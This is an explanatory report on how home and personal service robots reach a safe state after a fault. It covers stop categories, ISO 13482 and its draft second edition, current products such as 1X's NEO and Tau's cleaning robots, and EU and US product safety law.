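# Safe states for home and personal service robots

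## What a safe state is, and what a factory provides that a home does not

A safe state is the condition a machine enters and stays in after something goes wrong, so that it no longer threatens people. For most machines, this means standing still with the power off. Engineers developed the idea for factories, where a robot arm usually has a fixed base and a fence around it. Homes have had small robots, such as vacuum cleaners, for more than twenty years, and companies have now begun to sell larger ones that carry things and do several chores. These are service robots, which do useful tasks for people outside industrial production and have their own safety standard, ISO 13482. Some walk on two legs. Many move using a foundation-model policy, a large trained network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into motion. A home has no fence or trained staff, so a safe state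 that depends on either in a factory needs a substitute in a home.

### The vocabulary of stopping

A microwave oven illustrates two basic terms, safe state and safety function. The oven is in its safe state when the magnetron, the part that makes the microwaves, is off. The door switch that turns the magnetron off performs a safety function, which is any function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. If the switch sticks, the oven can keep heating with the door open and show no other sign of a fault, so makers fit more than one switch.

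A person starts an emergency stop with one deliberate action, such as pressing the red button on a home treadmill. Under ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, the button backs up other protection and cannot replace it, because it works only if someone notices the danger and is near enough to act. The machine itself starts a protective stop when a sensor or monitor detects danger. For example, a robot lawnmower halts its blade when a child lifts it.

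What happens to the power is a separate matter. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

| Stop category | What happens | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes close | Someone pulls the plug on a running fan |
| 1 | The machine slows down under control, then the power goes off | A washing machine brakes its drum from a spin, then switches the motor off |
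| 2 | The machine halts under control and the motors stay powered | A robot stops in the hall and holds a full tray level |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a machine that must hold something up, but its motors stay powered, so a control fault can make it move again. An unplugged fan is fail-passive, meaning it stays safe without energy or computation. A humanoid standing still on two legs is in an active safe state, which lasts only while the robot keeps balancing, so it falls if it loses power.

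Safety functions also differ in how reliably they work. ISO 13849-1, the standard on the safety-related parts of control systems, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e, which correspond to rates of dangerous failure, meaning failure that leaves the function unable to act when needed. The rate is one failure per 10,000 to 100,000 hours of running at PL a, one per 1 million to 10 million hours at PL d, and one per 10 million to 100 million hours at PL e. For example, a sensor that stops a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs would be in the PL a range if it failed dangerously about once in five years of continuous running, and in the PL e range if it did so about once in five thousand years.

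These rates are small for one robot, but the failures add up across many. If 10,000 homes each ran a robot for four hours a day, the robots would run a total of 14.6 million hours a year. At PL d, about one to fifteen of them would lose a given safety function in that year. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the wrong place before anyone finds the fault.

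### One stop in a fenced cell

For example, a robot arm in a factory might lift metal parts from a rack into a press. A fence closes off three sides of the cell. Workers load the rack from the fourth side, where a light curtain (a column of infrared emitters facing a column of receivers) covers the opening. A worker who steps through too early breaks a beam.

The curtain's output signals switch off within a few hundredths of a second. They run along two separate wires to the safety controller, the reliability-rated hardware and software that carries out safety functions apart from the computer that steers the arm. One damaged wire therefore cannot prevent the controller from detecting the event, and the controller also stops the arm if the signals disagree. It does this by cutting power to the motors, which is called a category 0 stop. Springs close the arm's brakes unless current holds them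 open, so the brakes close when the power is cut, and the arm stops after moving a little further.

Engineers measured that travel when they built the cell. If the arm takes half a second to stop after a beam is broken, and a person walks at 1.6 metres a second (the usual design figure), the curtain has to stand at least 0.8 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach, plus an allowance for a hand that gets through before the beams detect it. This gap is called the separation distance.

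When the worker steps back out of the cell, a restart interlock keeps the arm still until someone deliberately releases it. The reset button is outside the fence, out of reach from inside, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell. A trained worker checks that the cell is empty, presses reset, and then starts the cycle with a second control.

Nearly all of this depends on things outside the robot. The beam is a good trigger because the fence leaves only one way in. The 0.8-metre distance stays correct because the arm's base and the opening never move. The interlock is only about as reliable as the worker who looks before pressing the button. If the curtain fails, there is a red emergency stop button on a post nearby, and a colleague knows where it is. Everyone in the building is an adult whose employer has explained the cell and can discipline anyone who climbs the fence.

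Factories have kept these supports for humanoids too. BMW tried a humanoid made by the American company Figure at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for ten months in 2025. According to Market Business News, BMW reported using extra safety barriers and partitions in the pilot.

### The same stop in a flat

A home robot might be walking through a two-room flat, carrying a laundry basket, when a toddler runs at it from behind the sofa. An eighty-year-old woman lives in the flat with her daughter's family, a friend is visiting for coffee, and there is a dog.

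A home robot has no fence around it, so there is no single entrance to guard. The dangerous area moves with the robot, and people live inside it. The sensors that replace the light curtain must be on the robot, cover every direction and work even when a laundry basket blocks part of their view. No engineer has measured the room. A sofa can hide a child until she is perhaps a metre away, and a loose rug or a wet patch by the dog's bowl changes how far the robot slides or steps before it stops. The robot may also stop in the only doorway, blocking it.

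A home also lacks the factory's adults-only rule. A two-year-old is a little under 90 centimetres tall, so her head is at about the height of a kitchen worktop, where a robot's hands do much of their work. She does not know what a stop means and may see a motionless robot as something to climb. The dog cannot learn the rules, the friend has never seen the manual, and the older resident may have heard it explained once, months ago.

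If the stop button is on the robot, someone has to reach towards the machine that is frightening them. If it is in a phone app, the phone may be in another room. Someone with a stiff hip may not get to either in time, and a toddler may press either one. A home has no fenced-off area around the robot, so whoever resets it is in the same room and probably wants it to finish the laundry.

Sometimes nobody will be home. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch statement for 1X's humanoid, describes owners who give the robot a list of chores and a time to do them, then come back to a cleaner home. If the robot stops while they are out, it may be left alone with a pet.

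Of the factory's safeguards, only the safety controller, the power cut and the brakes carry over to the home, because they are inside the machine. Even cutting the power may not make a two-legged robot safe. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall over, and may thrash about and hit someone as they try to get up. A person who tries to lift one may get pinched by its grippers. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," Goldberg said.

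### Why a home leans on design

Engineers who follow ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, reduce risk in a fixed order. They first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, for instance by cutting weight or closing a gap where a finger would fit. They then add guards and protective devices for the remaining risk, with the emergency stop as a supplement. Finally, they use instructions, warnings and training to address any risk that is left.

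The order follows from how each measure can fail. A light arm stays light, but a sensor can break or miss a child behind a sofa, and an instruction works only if somebody reads, remembers and obeys it. A factory can realistically meet that last condition because the employer can train people and check that they comply. In the flat above, quite possibly nobody within reach of the robot has opened the manual, and the only protective devices are those the robot can carry, so safety depends mostly on the design.

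Makers of home robots reduce hazards through design, at least in part. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), a soft polymer body, covered joints without pinch points, and tendon drives with little moving mass. Weave Robotics goes further with its Isaac 1, which has wheels and no fingers, according to Popa (2026), *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*. The wheels prevent most falls. Makers can also rule out hazardous tasks. 1X blocks cooking on the first NEOs, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Some factory robots are designed in the same way. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company with a wheeled humanoid for assembly work, advertises light, tendon-driven arms that give way on contact, and argues that safety should come from the robot's construction instead of from software that restrains it.

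That is a sales argument, and it has limits. Padding does not protect people from a hot kettle the robot is carrying. 1X lists NEO's walking speed as 1.4 metres a second and its top running speed as 6.2. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the 30 kg robot has about twenty times as much energy at its top speed as at a walk. If only software keeps the robot from running indoors, the speed limit is itself a safety function, and the owner has reason to ask how reliable it is.

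### What is on sale or at work in homes in late 2026

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, opened orders for its home robot NEO on October 28, 2025. The robot is 168 cm tall and costs $20,000 with priority delivery, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later. 1X promised the first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States, and deliveries to other countries from 2027.

On April 30, 2026, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at its factory in Hayward, California, and said that the robots were going to its research lab and to internal home testing. It also said that the first year's capacity, over 10,000 units, had sold out in five days, though the Czech site SMARTmania notes that these sales were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit. Later in 2026, SMARTmania wrote that employees had been first in line to try the early robots at home, and that some American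 customers should get theirs before the end of the year. In the autumn, Market Business News still described the delivery terms as company plans. Neither site reports a NEO in a paying customer's home, so deliveries to customers should count as planned and unconfirmed.

By default, a 1X model called Redwood controls NEO, but early owners' robots can do only basic tasks on their own. For anything harder, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, who steers the robot remotely through a VR headset. According to SMARTmania, the employee can connect only after the owner agrees by voice or phone, and the light rings at the robot's ears change colour during the session. Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, using an app and a headset. In one early press trial, NEO nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, even though a person was in control throughout.

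Weave's Isaac 1 is much cheaper. Popa reported its launch in July 2026 at $7,999, for folding laundry and tidying up. A launch is weaker evidence than a robot in a customer's home, and the clearest handovers to buyers have been in China. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that PrimeBOT began handing over two models of personal robot in seven Chinese cities on October 1, 2026, with prices starting at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). The robots are meant for companionship as well as help, and the article doesn't give the number that went to households.

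Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells cleaning visits and keeps the robots, which are G1s, small humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree. The G1 is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek article based on a Reuters report. In August, Tau was charging $30 an hour (Song, 2026, *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*). By early November it had done a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), which gives the price as $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. On December 3, Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, still gave the price as $30 an hour, and wrote that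 only selected applicants could book and that a person operated each robot from a central location with help from AI.

Tau has in effect brought some of the factory's supports into the home. According to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), its terms require an adult to be there for the whole visit, let the household declare rooms or corners off limits, and allow anyone present to stop the visit. A remote operator watches every clean but cannot hear a shouted "stop" through the robot, because its microphones stay off. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that the technicians also watch for people who come too close and can put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor.

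Such an arrangement depends on the operator's connection and equipment. On the first visit that MIT Technology Review booked, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment, according to Newsroom America. Weinzierl also said the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help, whereas Koch had said in August that people mostly decided where it vacuumed. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029.

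## What ISO 13482 requires when a service robot stops

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work among people outside factories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in February 2014. A committee has since drafted a second edition, but the first still appears to be current in late 2026. The standard differs from factory practice mainly by allowing a robot to reach a safe state without stopping or losing power. This gives makers of home robots more options, but they also have to prove that more functions are reliable.

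### What the 2014 edition covers

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers non-medical service robots that contribute directly to people's quality of life, and focuses on three types. Mobile servant robots, which would include NEO and Isaac 1, travel around and handle objects or exchange information. Physical assistant robots add to a person's strength or ability, for instance as a wearable suit or a powered walking aid. Person carrier robots transport people.

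Users can be of any age or ability. When manufacturers list a design's hazards, they must consider wrong decisions by the robot, users with very different knowledge and physical condition, and people or animals that jump in front of it "from the side or from a higher level". These conditions match the flat in the previous section fairly well. The 2014 edition also covers pets and property where appropriate, so the dog and the toddler each count as a "safety-related object".

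### Stopping, or slowing down instead

The 2014 edition defines a safe state as a condition in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard". The definition does not mention power or standstill. A robot moving very slowly beside a seated person could meet it, as could a humanoid balancing with its motors on. A robot that has stopped while holding a pan of hot oil above a child presumably could not.

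A protective stop is an interruption that lets the robot's motion end in an orderly way. The 2014 edition ties it to zones that can move with the robot:

- In the monitored space, sensors can detect a person, a pet or an object that needs protection.
- In the safeguarded space, detection has to trigger a safety function. The robot might change course, slow down, limit its force or stop.
- In the protective stop space, the robot has to stop.

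The zones can grow or shrink as the robot changes shape, for example when it picks up a laundry basket. If a guest walked toward it across an open living room, the robot would slow down first and stop only if the guest kept coming. The robot might not detect a toddler behind the sofa until the child was already inside the protective stop space, in which case it would skip the slowing-down stage.

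The committee explained its thinking in ISO (2019), a technical report on how to apply the standard. Because people are so close to these robots, the committee does not consider a protective stop the only way to reach a safe state. A robot can also adjust its speed to the distance and relative speed of whatever is near it. This avoids some problems of halting, such as a robot freezing in a doorway every time somebody walks past. However, speed control and obstacle avoidance then become safety functions, which are harder to verify than a relay that cuts the power.

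Clause 6.2 of ISO 13482:2014 covers stopping. The standard lists IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850 as indispensable for its use, so the factory rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 also applies to home robots.

A protective stop has more latitude because its definition does not mention power, so it is compatible with category 2. ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard that ISO 13482 complements, allowed category 2 protective stops in its 2011 edition, provided that the robot monitored its own standstill and cut power if it moved unexpectedly. Unlike a two-legged robot, a wheeled robot can use any of the three categories without falling over. ISO has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for two-legged robots.

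### How reliable the stop has to be

Under ISO 13482, the manufacturer uses a risk assessment to determine each safety function's required performance level, the lowest PL it may have. Clause 6 of the 2014 edition recommends levels for typical functions, with different recommendations for the high-risk and low-risk sub-types of each robot type. According to ISO's guidance, these are only a starting point. If the manufacturer's own assessment gives a higher level, the function has to meet it. The manufacturer should have substantial reasons for using a lower level and document them.

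The assessment depends on a few judgements. Harm is slight if it usually heals and serious if it usually does not. Exposure is either seldom and short, or frequent and long. The manufacturer also rates how often the dangerous event is likely to happen, and whether the person could notice it and get out of the way. To set the performance level, the guidance merges exposure and likelihood into one factor, which leaves three choices with two options each. The usual graph in ISO 13849-1 then gives these grades:

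| | The person can avoid it | The person cannot avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight harm, rare exposure | a | b |
| Slight harm, frequent exposure | b | c |
| Serious harm, rare exposure | c | d |
| Serious harm, frequent exposure | d | e |

One of the guidance's examples is a robot that fetches and carries things for elderly people in private homes. It has a wheeled base, one arm and a tray, is 1.5 metres tall, weighs 150 kg and travels at up to 1 metre per second. The guidance puts it in the high-risk sub-type because it is neither small nor light.

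Suppose this robot drives into a two-year-old and presses her against a kitchen cabinet. The safety function, a stop on contact, ends the pressing but cannot undo the first impact. The manufacturer therefore has to rate what happens if the function fails and the robot keeps pushing. With 150 kg behind the push, the injury could be permanent, so the harm is rated as serious. The child lives in the flat and the robot works there for hours every day, so exposure is frequent. She can't be expected to see the danger and step aside, so avoidance is rated as not possible. Together, these ratings give PL e.

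The robot's dimensions and speed in this example come from the guidance, and the grades come from ISO 13849-1. The child and the three ratings are illustrative, and another assessor might rate the case differently. If the only person in the home were a healthy adult who could step aside, the same robot would need PL d. If a 30 kg robot had motors too weak to cause lasting injury, harm to the child would be slight and the required grade would fall to PL c. Design can therefore lower the required grade by two levels. According to the guidance, inherently safe design can also move a robot from the high-risk sub-type to the low-risk one.

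Among the 10,000 robots in the previous section, at most one or two would lose the contact stop each year at PL e. At PL c, which corresponds to one dangerous failure per 330,000 to 1 million hours, about 15 to 44 would lose it.

The weakest part of the method is probably the severity rating. According to ISO, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised figures in 2014 for the pain or injury a collision causes. The committee expected to add more complete data for children, elderly people and pregnant women in a later edition. A manufacturer that rates a collision with a child as slight harm lowers the requirement by two grades, and without agreed figures an outsider will struggle to show that the rating is wrong. The guidance also makes the manufacturer responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable, based on "the current values of society". This principle is reasonable, but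 two companies could apply it to the same robot and reach different answers.

### What the second edition changes

National standards bodies voted on a draft of the second edition between August 27 and November 19, 2024. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), is broader than the first edition and covers personal and professional service robots, whether stationary, mobile or wearable. The committee removed the clauses on person carriers, and the draft has no requirements for transporting people. It has a separate, detailed clause on wearable robots.

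Several clauses of the draft apply directly to the problems of stopping in a home. The household examples here do not come from the draft.

| Subject in the 2024 draft | A household case it could apply to |
|---|---|
| Stability while carrying loads and after a collision (4.10) | A dog runs into a robot that is holding a full laundry basket |
| Autonomous decisions and actions (4.12) | A robot picks up something it has mistaken for a toy |
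| Stopping functions and braking (6.2) | A robot has to halt on a wet kitchen floor |
| Start and restart interlocks (6.3) | Somebody wants the robot to carry on after a stop |
| Stability control (6.7) | A humanoid has to stay upright after someone bumps it |
| Moving the robot in an emergency (6.10) | A halted robot blocks the only doorway |
| Cyber security and data privacy (6.15) | A stranger gets into the app that steers the robot |

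The draft also has clauses on wireless or detachable command devices and on unauthorised use, which matter when the stop button is on a phone. An annex gives an example of how to test braking distance.

The draft gives more space to the required performance of safety functions, with a seventeen-page Annex C. The annex is normative, which in ISO's usage means it contains requirements, whereas the 2019 guidance described the levels in the first edition as recommendations. The manufacturer still has to determine severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance. Annex D works through an example using either performance levels or safety integrity levels (SIL), a similar scale from another standard. None of the nine lettered annexes is devoted to injury limits, but the draft repeats a 2014 warning that the figures in ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 metres a second used for the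 factory light curtain, may not suit elderly people and children.

Both editions exclude toys, medical robots, industrial robots, military robots, and robots that fly or travel on water. The draft also excludes cleaning robots and mowers that have their own standards, such as IEC 60335-2-2 for vacuum cleaners and IEC 60335-2-107 for robotic mowers. This probably removes most robots now in homes from its scope. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts consumer robot sales at almost 34.2 million in 2025, mainly mass-market domestic machines. It also reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids that year, for commercial and professional use.

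The draft covers a robot with several uses if any one of them is in scope, so a robot that folds laundry and also vacuums would be covered. But both editions exclude robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. 1X lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres a second for NEO, which is about 22 km/h. Read literally, the standard does not apply to NEO unless something limits it to 20 km/h.

The draft also has a narrower scope, "limited primarily to human safety", and omits the 2014 wording on domestic animals and property. This is a step backwards for owners who leave a robot alone with a dog.

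### Which edition applies in December 2026

The revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO registered the final draft for approval on July 24, 2025. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue entry for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the draft at stage 50.00, which means ISO has the final text but its members have not yet started the formal vote.

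Some in the industry already refer to the new edition as if it had been published. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, mentions "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". The year may come from a planned date, since one catalogue entry for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), lists a publication date of March 22, 2026 but gives the status as "Not Published".

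In July 2026 the online store of ANSI, the American standards institute, still marked ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) as the most recent version, and in August Serbia's standards institute still listed it as published. ISO may have published the second edition in the autumn, but without a record of that, the 2014 edition should be treated as current. Manufacturers designing a robot now would be sensible to check it against both editions.

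In January 2025, Japan issued JIS B 8446-4, a national standard for mobile working robots with manipulators. A home robot with arms that folds laundry would come close to that description. ISO's April 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), is meant to contain the requirements that service and industrial robots share. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, which distinguishes a factory cell from a home.

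### Certificates

An ISO 13482 certificate means that a testing organisation has checked a particular model against the standard for a stated use. Early certificates went to single-purpose assistive devices. Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed in which one half separates to become a wheelchair, received one in 2014. SGS (2026), a testing company, offers certification for service robots in settings such as food service, healthcare and elderly care. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) has rules for certifying personal care robots to JIS B 8445, Japan's version of ISO 13482.

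No public certificate to ISO 13482 has turned up for the newer home robots NEO, Isaac 1 or the G1. TÜV Rheinland's *TÜV莱茵在IFA 2026为多款机器人产品颁证，助力中国企业拓展全球市场* (2026), a Chinese-language press release, announced certificates for several robots at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September. The companies included AGIBOT, which makes humanoids, and Ecovacs and Roborock, which are best known for robot vacuum cleaners. The products included home service robots, a consumer exoskeleton and lawnmowers. These fall under different standards, so a certificate from that event is not in itself evidence of compliance with ISO 13482.

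Buyers should also check what use a certificate covers. According to the ISO guidance, even identical robots carry different risks when they work in different surroundings or with different groups of users. A certificate for a robot that serves restaurant tables would be little evidence of its safety in a flat with a toddler. Anyone who changes a robot's software beyond the limits the manufacturer specified has to do a new risk assessment. When a home robot gains skills through updates, the manufacturer will usually be the one making the change, so it has to know whether each update stays within the original limits.

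### Robots without a fixed list of tasks

One criticism of ISO 13482 is that the committee wrote it for robots with defined tasks. Its method does start with the manufacturer setting the robot's limits, meaning where it will work and what for, before looking for hazards. In the guidance's example, the 150 kg robot fetches objects, puts them away and pours drinks. It works on flat floors without steps and on slopes of less than 5 degrees. It does not handle knives, burning objects or very hot ones. Each limit removes a hazard that a stop function would otherwise have to deal with.

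A robot that runs on a foundation-model policy and accepts spoken requests has no such list by default. Its owner can ask for a bread knife, or for something no engineer thought of. The manufacturer can still set limits, as 1X did when it blocked cooking on the first NEOs, but it then has to enforce them however a request is phrased.

In 2019 the committee described the autonomy of personal care robots as still low and often limited to simple decisions. On that basis, the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does on its own, and users are not responsible for harm from its decisions as long as they use it as intended. The manufacturer has to judge which actions the robot can take alone without unacceptable risk. If it cannot make that judgement for an open-ended set of requests, it follows that the robot should not carry them all out.

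The committee also expected autonomy to grow and said the clause on autonomous decisions and actions was "likely to be expanded in future revisions". In the 2024 draft, that clause takes up about a page, much as it did in 2014. The final text could differ, and the new requirements on sensing and cyber security may cover some of what an expanded clause would have covered.

The criticism is weaker for the stop itself. A stop on contact works the same way whether the robot is carrying towels or doing something nobody foresaw, and the manufacturer can set the stop's performance level from the robot's weight, its force and the people in the home. The criticism is stronger for harm that does not come from the robot's motion. If a robot hands a child the wrong bottle or leaves a pan on a lit stove, even a perfectly reliable stop a minute later does not help.

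## Product laws and appliance standards for home robots

ISO 13482 is voluntary, so a company can sell a home robot without following it. Product law determines whether the company has to show anyone that the robot is safe. In the European Union, the United States and China, the manufacturer is mainly responsible for showing this, and in most cases nobody outside the company has to check a robot before it goes on sale.

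| | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The manufacturer assesses the robot, keeps a technical file and signs a declaration. From January 2027, an outside body must assess certain machine-learning safety systems. | The manufacturer reports dangerous products and serious accidents to national authorities. |
| United States | Home robots need no general safety approval or certificate. | Manufacturers, importers and sellers report hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours. |
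| China | The manufacturer has to meet any mandatory standards that apply. None is specific to humanoids yet. | The manufacturer reports dangerous defects to market regulators and recalls the product. |

### Which European law covers a robot that folds laundry

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on January 20, 2027. The date applies to each unit, not to the model. Shops can keep selling units that entered the EU market under the old directive, but identical units that enter on or after January 20 must meet the new regulation. 1X plans to deliver its NEO robot outside the United States from 2027, so the new rules would apply to nearly all NEOs that reach Europe, if NEO counts as machinery.

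The EU Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" if the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive covers them. Almost every home robot has Wi-Fi, which makes it radio equipment, so the exclusion applies if the robot is also a household appliance. The earlier Machinery Directive had the same exclusion, and the European Commission's guide to it described household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking. Garden machines fell outside the exclusion. The regulation therefore covers robot lawn mowers but not robot vacuum cleaners.

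A humanoid that vacuums and folds laundry does housekeeping, which suggests that the appliance rules apply. But the EU lists the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as a standard for meeting the Machinery Directive, which would make little sense if all home service robots were appliances. Intertek also links the new edition to the Machinery Regulation. Treating such a robot as machinery is the more cautious choice, because the Radio Equipment Directive sets only general safety requirements and has no detailed rules on stopping.

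### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a stop

Annex III of the regulation contains the safety requirements for machines. A machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, after which the energy supply to its motors must be cut off. If the motors need to stay powered, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. These two rules roughly match stop categories 1 and 2.

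A separate chapter on mobile machines exempts the "travelling function" from these rules. While travelling, a machine only has to be able to slow down, stop, brake and stay put safely under every load, speed, floor and slope that the manufacturer allows. On a wheeled robot with an arm, the wheels clearly follow the travel rule and the arm follows the general one. A humanoid uses its legs both to walk and to stand while it works at a kitchen counter, and the text is unclear about which rule applies to the legs when it is standing.

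An emergency stop has to end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid that sits down when someone presses the button seems to fit that wording better than one that collapses. Under the regulation, when current technology cannot meet an objective, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible.

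Other requirements depend on how the robot operates:

- **Working on its own.** An autonomous mobile machine must either stay in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles near it. A home has no such zone, so the robot needs the sensors. Since the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 leaves out pets, a manufacturer that follows the new edition may have to show separately that its robot detects a dog.
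- **Working while the owner is out.** Where relevant, an autonomous machine needs a function that lets a human supervisor receive alerts from a distance and stop it, start it or send it to a safe state. The supervisor may give these orders only while able to see the robot and its working area, directly or through a camera. If the function is off, the robot must not run. The regulation leaves open whether an owner glancing at a phone in the office would be an adequate supervisor.
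- **Working under remote control.** The robot must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected confirmation signal fails to arrive in time. This would cover a 1X employee steering NEO through a headset whose connection drops.

Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that are designed for varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their "defined task and movement space", and any software-based safety system they use must keep records of its safety decisions for a year. A manufacturer can define a home robot's movement space fairly easily, for example as one floor of a flat, but defining the task presents the same problem as setting an open-ended robot's limits under ISO 13482.

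### When an outside body has to assess the robot

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. It writes a technical file with the risk assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Nobody has to submit the file before the first sale, but the manufacturer has to keep it for at least ten years and show it to the authorities on request, including the source code if they need it to check compliance. An importer has to confirm that the manufacturer has done all this.

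Annex I lists the exceptions. According to the European Parliament's summary, six categories always need an outside assessment, and two of them involve machine learning. One is a safety component "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The other is a machine with such a system built in, for which the outside assessment covers only that system. If a robot used a trained network to recognise a toddler and trigger the protective stop, a notified body (a testing organisation that a government has approved for this work) might have to assess the network, but not the arms or the battery.

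The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines a sample robot, and the manufacturer then checks that production matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, it examines every unit, which would be impractical for a mass-market product.

Whether the rule covers the toddler detector depends on the word "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, the word means a system that keeps learning after sale, so a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes would not be covered. A broader reading includes any safety behaviour that comes from training instead of from rules an engineer wrote. The narrow reading is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but the broad one fits the reason for the rule, since a frozen network is also difficult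 to check. Until the authorities or a court settle this, a careful manufacturer would consult a notified body.

A simpler way to avoid the question is to keep the trained network out of the safety functions. If a conventional scanner and a separate safety controller stop the robot, the network that steers it does not ensure a safety function, and the manufacturer can self-assess the robot. Presence detectors and safety logic units are also in Annex I, but in a part that allows self-assessment if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the EU has published, and products that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This gives manufacturers a good reason to choose the conventional design.

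The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of rules for machinery. In July 2026 the EU changed this with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Machinery now follows its own law, and only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply to it directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine.

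The Omnibus amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, obliges the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation. The new rules must apply by August 2, 2028, and include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Home robots will therefore come under the Machinery Regulation for about a year and a half without these additions. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

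A robot that counts as a household appliance would be treated differently, because the 2024 AI Act lists the Radio Equipment Directive among the laws to which its high-risk rules apply directly. It still would not automatically need a third-party assessment. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, if product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer does not lose that option merely because the product contains high-risk AI.

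### European duties after the sale

A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine breaks the rules must fix, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the national authorities at once if the machine presents a risk. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, adds duties for consumer products, including machinery and products that have no specific law. If a product causes a death or a serious injury, the manufacturer must report the accident through an EU web portal without undue delay. In a recall, it must offer consumers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. The regulation also covers risks that more specific laws do not, and requires companies to consider children, older people and any learning functions of the product.

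A software update can change who is responsible for a robot under the Machinery Regulation. Someone who makes a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that creates or increases a risk and calls for new protective measures, takes on the manufacturer's duties. An update that the manufacturer planned and assessed in advance does not count. The regulation also exempts owners who modify their own robots for their own use. If an owner installed a walking program from the internet on a humanoid, nobody would have to reassess the robot, although the exemption does not reduce the risk to visitors.

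### The United States before a sale

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for most household products, does not approve them in advance. A manufacturer has to certify a product only if a specific safety rule covers it, and no such rule covers home robots as a class. Toys and other children's products need independent tests, so a small robot designed for children would face stricter checks than a 30 kg humanoid used in a home with children.

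The CPSC can write a mandatory standard only if it finds that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that the benefits of the rule bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. It has to rely on a voluntary standard instead if that standard would reduce the risk enough and most of the industry is likely to follow it.

The most relevant voluntary standard is UL 3300, for "service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots". Its publisher is part of the UL group, best known for the safety mark on American electrical goods. Intertek lists UL 3300 among "North American requirements", but no federal law requires a company to meet it before selling a home robot. It can still become compulsory in practice, because a retailer or insurer can insist on it, a state or city can write it into law, and workplaces generally have to use electrical equipment that a recognised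 laboratory has approved. New York City, for example, requires electric bicycles sold there to meet a UL standard, after a series of battery fires.

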